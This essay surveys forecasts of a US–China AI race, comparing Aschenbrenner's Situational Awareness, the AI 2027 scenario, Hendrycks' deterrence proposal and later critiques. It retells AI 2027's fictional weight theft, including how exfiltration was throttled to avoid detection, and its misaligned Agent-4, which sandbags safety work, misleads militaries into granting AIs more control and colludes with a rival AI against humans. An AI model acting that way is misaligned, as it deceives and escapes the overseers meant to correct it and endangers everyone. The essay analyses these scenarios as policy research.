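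Aschenbrenner made the strongest case that being first would bring lasting power. He expected superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, who would fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead could do. The American-led coalition's technology was roughly that far ahead of Iraq's, though Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

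The coalition, however, had already built its weapons, while a government two years ahead in AI would still have to design, test and manufacture new ones. Aschenbrenner admitted that these steps could cause delays, but expected robot factories to overcome them. His example also shows a large lead shrinking, since by 2015 Russia and China were spending heavily to match the coalition's weapons.

Aschenbrenner went further and argued that the leading country could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. He wrote that better sensors would find the submarines and that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the missiles. Dafoe had worried in 2018 that AI able to find submarines would give the threatened country a reason to strike first. Aschenbrenner used the same possibility mainly to argue that the United States must win. If Aschenbrenner is right about the technology,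 Dafoe's worry becomes more serious, because China would have a strong reason to act before the drones were ready.

### Chips, and what China would steal

The commissioners had accused China of extracting AI knowledge from abroad, and Aschenbrenner was more specific about what its spies would want. In *Situational Awareness* he wrote that American laboratories were handing China the key secrets "on a silver platter". He thought American algorithms might soon be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that China could steal them easily. He added that it could also steal a model's weights and skip the training.

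Aschenbrenner disagreed with the commissioners about chips. China could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the size Nvidia had used for its A100, and he thought this was good enough. He estimated that Huawei's chip was only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's equivalent. He expected electricity to be the main limit on the largest clusters, and China had built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the entire US total.

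Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* stays closer to the commission's view. In its scenario, China makes chips about three years behind the frontier and smuggles in better ones, but has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Party hawks therefore propose a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to "neutralize the West's chip advantage". Their plan is more believable than the one Robert Work feared, in which China would capture the factories and use them, because the hawks would gain something even if the factories were destroyed. Estimates of Huawei's output made in 2026 also fit *AI 2027* better than Aschenbrenner's argument.

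### Governments, leads and sabotage

Dafoe had asked, without answering, when a government would take over AI research. Aschenbrenner answered that the American government would soon run "The Project", and that the country would then be in an all-out race with China if it was lucky and an all-out war if it was not. *Introducing AI 2027* describes a looser arrangement, in which companies become something like defence contractors. In the scenario, the Chinese government goes much further and merges its companies' AI research.

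On safety, Aschenbrenner imagined that the United States might have to delay for six months during very rapid progress to make sure it could control its AI. It could do this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Bostrom's 2017 article also used an example with six months of safety work, and compared a one-year lead with a one-month lead. Aschenbrenner may have borrowed from it, but six months is an obvious number to choose, and he doesn't name Bostrom in the passage.

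In the 2013 model, a leader's caution depends on the rival's hostility as well as on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get far ahead, but did not ask how much more dangerous China might become while it was losing. He wanted the United States then to impose safety rules on everybody else, as he thought it had done with nuclear weapons. He compared this with the offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. Stafford and Trager had used the same comparison in 2022 to argue for sharing some discoveries with a rival, but Aschenbrenner relied more on American military power.

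Hendrycks and colleagues also assumed that superintelligence could bring lasting dominance, but they came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that any great power would act if a rival was building it, so they proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which each state knows that others will sabotage any project that threatens their survival. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

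This was a large change for Schmidt, whose commission had wanted America to win. A country that accepts this kind of deterrence has to give up trying to win outright, or expect an attack if it gets close. Schmidt was still concerned about terrorists. He and Work had warned in 2021 that they would use AI, and the 2025 paper warns that AI could help them with hacking and viruses.

*AI 2027* cites the paper at the point where China considers war to stop America from getting too far ahead. In the story, however, sabotage works poorly. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent in late 2027 and 40 per cent by February 2028. Slowing a rival that much would help in a race, but it would not deter anyone who believed the winner would rule the world. The percentages are guesses, but it is fair to ask whether states could sabotage a well-defended project without bombing it.

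The commission had called the contest one of values. Aschenbrenner thought the stakes were higher, because a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detectors to make his rule permanent. He wanted people to remain able to find and correct their mistakes, and he said his argument did not depend on Western values being better. The argument applies to any government, including an American one, and in *AI 2027* some of the American executives and officials who control the AI fantasise about taking over the world.

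### One example in full: the theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up the company's work on algorithms by 50 per cent in early 2026. If China stole the model's weights, Chinese research would speed up by nearly as much. An AI laboratory needs level 4 or 5 on RAND's five-level security scale to keep out a government. OpenBrain is at level 2 and reaches level 3 by the summer.

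In *AI 2027*, China's leader, who had preferred factories to software, commits to an AI push in mid-2026, when the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival OpenBrain. Chinese spies think they can steal a model's weights perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They decide to wait for a better model instead of stealing Agent-1 now, at the risk of being unable to steal the later one.

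By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's work on algorithms. OpenBrain keeps the model secret from the public but shows it to American officials. In February the president considers nationalising the company. His advisers from the technology industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to a Pentagon contract.

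In AI 2027, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and steal Agent-2's weights, with each server sending out about 4 per cent of the file. They keep every transfer below one gigabyte a second and use at most a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity in total, which makes the theft harder to spot. It takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the network detects the theft, but too late to stop it.

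The later decisions follow from the theft, or from the close race it helps to create:

1. **February:** the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage, because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.
2. **May:** the Pentagon requires security clearances at OpenBrain. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, and also people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will talk to outsiders. One spy remains.
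3. **August:** DeepCent is two months behind and likely to fall further back. China makes overtures about arms control, but American officials would rather increase their lead. The White House tightens chip controls and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.
4. **September:** researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using it. Executives hesitate because a pause could give China the lead.
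5. **October:** after a leak to the *New York Times*, a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to continue.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. By November the American lead has grown to three months, and China offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The president agrees. The American and Chinese AIs later make a deal with each other against the humans, and humanity does not survive.

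In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model whose reasoning people can read, but which speeds up research 20 times instead of 70, and so it loses its lead. The president then closes the AGI projects of five other American companies and transfers most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. OpenBrain gradually regains its lead. China's AI betrays its government in secret negotiations, and the world ends up at peace under obvious American control.

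The theft matters to the plot because it keeps the race close. Without it, DeepCent would have been further behind, and the argument that America could not risk a pause would have been weaker. American competitors would still have been only months behind OpenBrain, but the president could take over their data centres, unlike China's.

The first ending also undermines the idea that a bigger lead makes development safer. OpenBrain's lead grows from two months to three, and its leaders use this as a reason to keep going. Three months is still short, so Aschenbrenner could reply that the story never tests a healthy lead. But nobody in the president's office asks how large a lead would be enough, a question the commissioners had also left unanswered.

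A reader objected that China might not need to steal weights again, since it could train its own models on the answers of a stolen or public model. One of the scenario's writers agreed that a second theft was also very plausible, and said it had been a toss-up when they wrote the story. The close race therefore depends on China finding some way to make up for its lack of chips, but not necessarily through exactly one theft.

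### What the scenarios left behind

*AI 2027* does not use Lee's argument that China has an advantage in user data. OpenBrain trains its models on data that earlier models produce, and pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. The notes put this at about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year. An American company can buy this work without a large home market. The scenario also uses AlphaGo as a precedent for machines that improve by learning from their own best efforts.

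Unemployment, which Lee called the real crisis, stays in the background of AI 2027. By October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only 1 per cent in a year because AI has created other jobs. People protest, and the government offers training and unemployment insurance. After superintelligence arrives in the second ending, most people live on government jobs or a generous basic income. Lee had doubted that a basic income would be enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention the danger of a society that lives for entertainment, but only in a few paragraphs near the end.

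The commission wanted regular talks with China even while the two countries competed. Aschenbrenner thought that by the time both governments took AI seriously enough to discuss safety, each would be too afraid of falling behind to keep a deal. The difficulty is real, though his comparison with climate treaties doesn't prove his claim. In *AI 2027*, diplomats consider an international research project and an inspection agency, but neither government trusts the technology for checking compliance. The two countries reach a deal only after superintelligent AIs have taken over the negotiations.

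The commissioners had also rejected the comparison with the race to the Moon, but AGI gave the AI race something closer to a single goal. The timetable in *AI 2027* puts a superhuman programmer in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. Superintelligence is a turning point in the contest but does not end it, since in both endings the two countries go on building robots and weapons well into 2028.

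Of these scenarios, *AI 2027* kept the most of Dafoe's caution. The officials in its story ask questions like his, such as whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and how anyone would enforce a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in their story. Aschenbrenner also admitted he was uncertain about China's intentions, but he wanted the United States to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort."

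### AI that does the research, and AI with its own aims

Bostrom had considered AI that improves AI before 2025, but Lee and the commission hardly had. *AI 2027* added numbers and dates to the idea and made it central to a contest between two countries. It measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI.

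| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 4 |
| June 2027 | 10 |
| August 2027 | 25 |
| September 2027 | 50 |

The multiplier covers only algorithms, not compute, so a multiplier of 10 makes progress as a whole only about five times faster.

The characters panic over a two-month gap because, at the August rate, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in two months as people working without AI would in more than four years. DeepCent improves its algorithms only 10 times as fast as people without AI would, so the gap widens every week.

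The other big addition is an AI with its own aims. The 2013 model treats an unsafe AI only as a risk of disaster. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 can plan and is misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its developers did not intend. It deliberately does poor work when asked to help make AI safe. Another model, Agent-3, detects this because Agent-4 does better on some of these tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests that the noise disrupts the sabotage.

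In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI can take advantage of a race. Agent-4's successor tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Each military then gives its AI more control. The leaders in *2034* misunderstood each other without help, but here the AIs mislead them deliberately. *AI 2027* also weakens the assumption that either America or China has to win, because both lose in its first ending. Aschenbrenner also took the problem of controlling superhuman AI seriously, but he treated it as an unsolved technical problem that a country with enough time could probably solve.

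### Criticism and revisions up to 2026

*Against Aschenbrenner* objected that *Situational Awareness* made the dangerous race it described more likely by treating AI as a matter of national security. It drew on Nathan Sears (2023), who thought governments had failed to remove threats to humanity in the 20th century because they put national security ahead of everyone's security. Later in 2024, a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, which is consistent with the objection but doesn't show that *Situational Awareness* caused the proposal. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, so he had a financial interest in persuading people.

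A scorecard from mid-2026, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, rated three of his predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that open models would fade. Although it is only one of eight, this mistake weakens his argument about China. He wanted to lock down the laboratories so that China could not get the best methods, but security achieves less if good models are free to download and Chinese companies publish many of them.

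His prediction that China would "wake up" to AGI has also been questioned. In a comment on *How Did Leopold Do?*, Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation, one reader argued that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Huawei. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably take every good chip it could get. The reply acknowledged that the evaluation had not covered China enough, and said it now had a separate section on China.

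In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics of the sabotage proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a rival's project whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question was how to make those threats stable. This is a good answer to people who think the proposal is reckless, but it doesn't help much with the problem in *AI 2027*, where the sabotage happens and the project continues.

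In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI both "turbulent and inevitable" and added a condition to his argument for democratic leadership. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main demand was that democracies not use AI in ways that made them more like their autocratic opponents. This condition addresses one weakness of the entente, that the winners might abuse their power, but not the doubt some people have that anybody has to build superintelligence soon. That doubt also undercuts the reasoning of a group within AI safety, described by Tegmark, who think their own side had better build superintelligence because it is inevitable.

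Alexander, who wrote much of the prose in *AI 2027*, later argued that safety rules would not hand the race to China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he started from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimated that the rules people were proposing would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that came off the advantage, it would fall from 10 to about 9.8. This is compatible with *AI 2027*, in which America loses ground by abandoning its best model for a weaker one, but it means politicians can't use the story to show that ordinary safety rules would lose the race.

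The best-known revisions to *AI 2027* concern its dates. In notes added to the scenario in 2025, its writers explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median was somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. A delay would give China longer to build chip factories and power stations, so the lack of compute that holds DeepCent back in 2027 might be less severe by the early 2030s.

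The number of competitors has also changed. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, centers on one American company and one Chinese one. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario on the blog of the same team, the AI Futures Project, begins with a race between four competitors, three of them American companies. That is closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.
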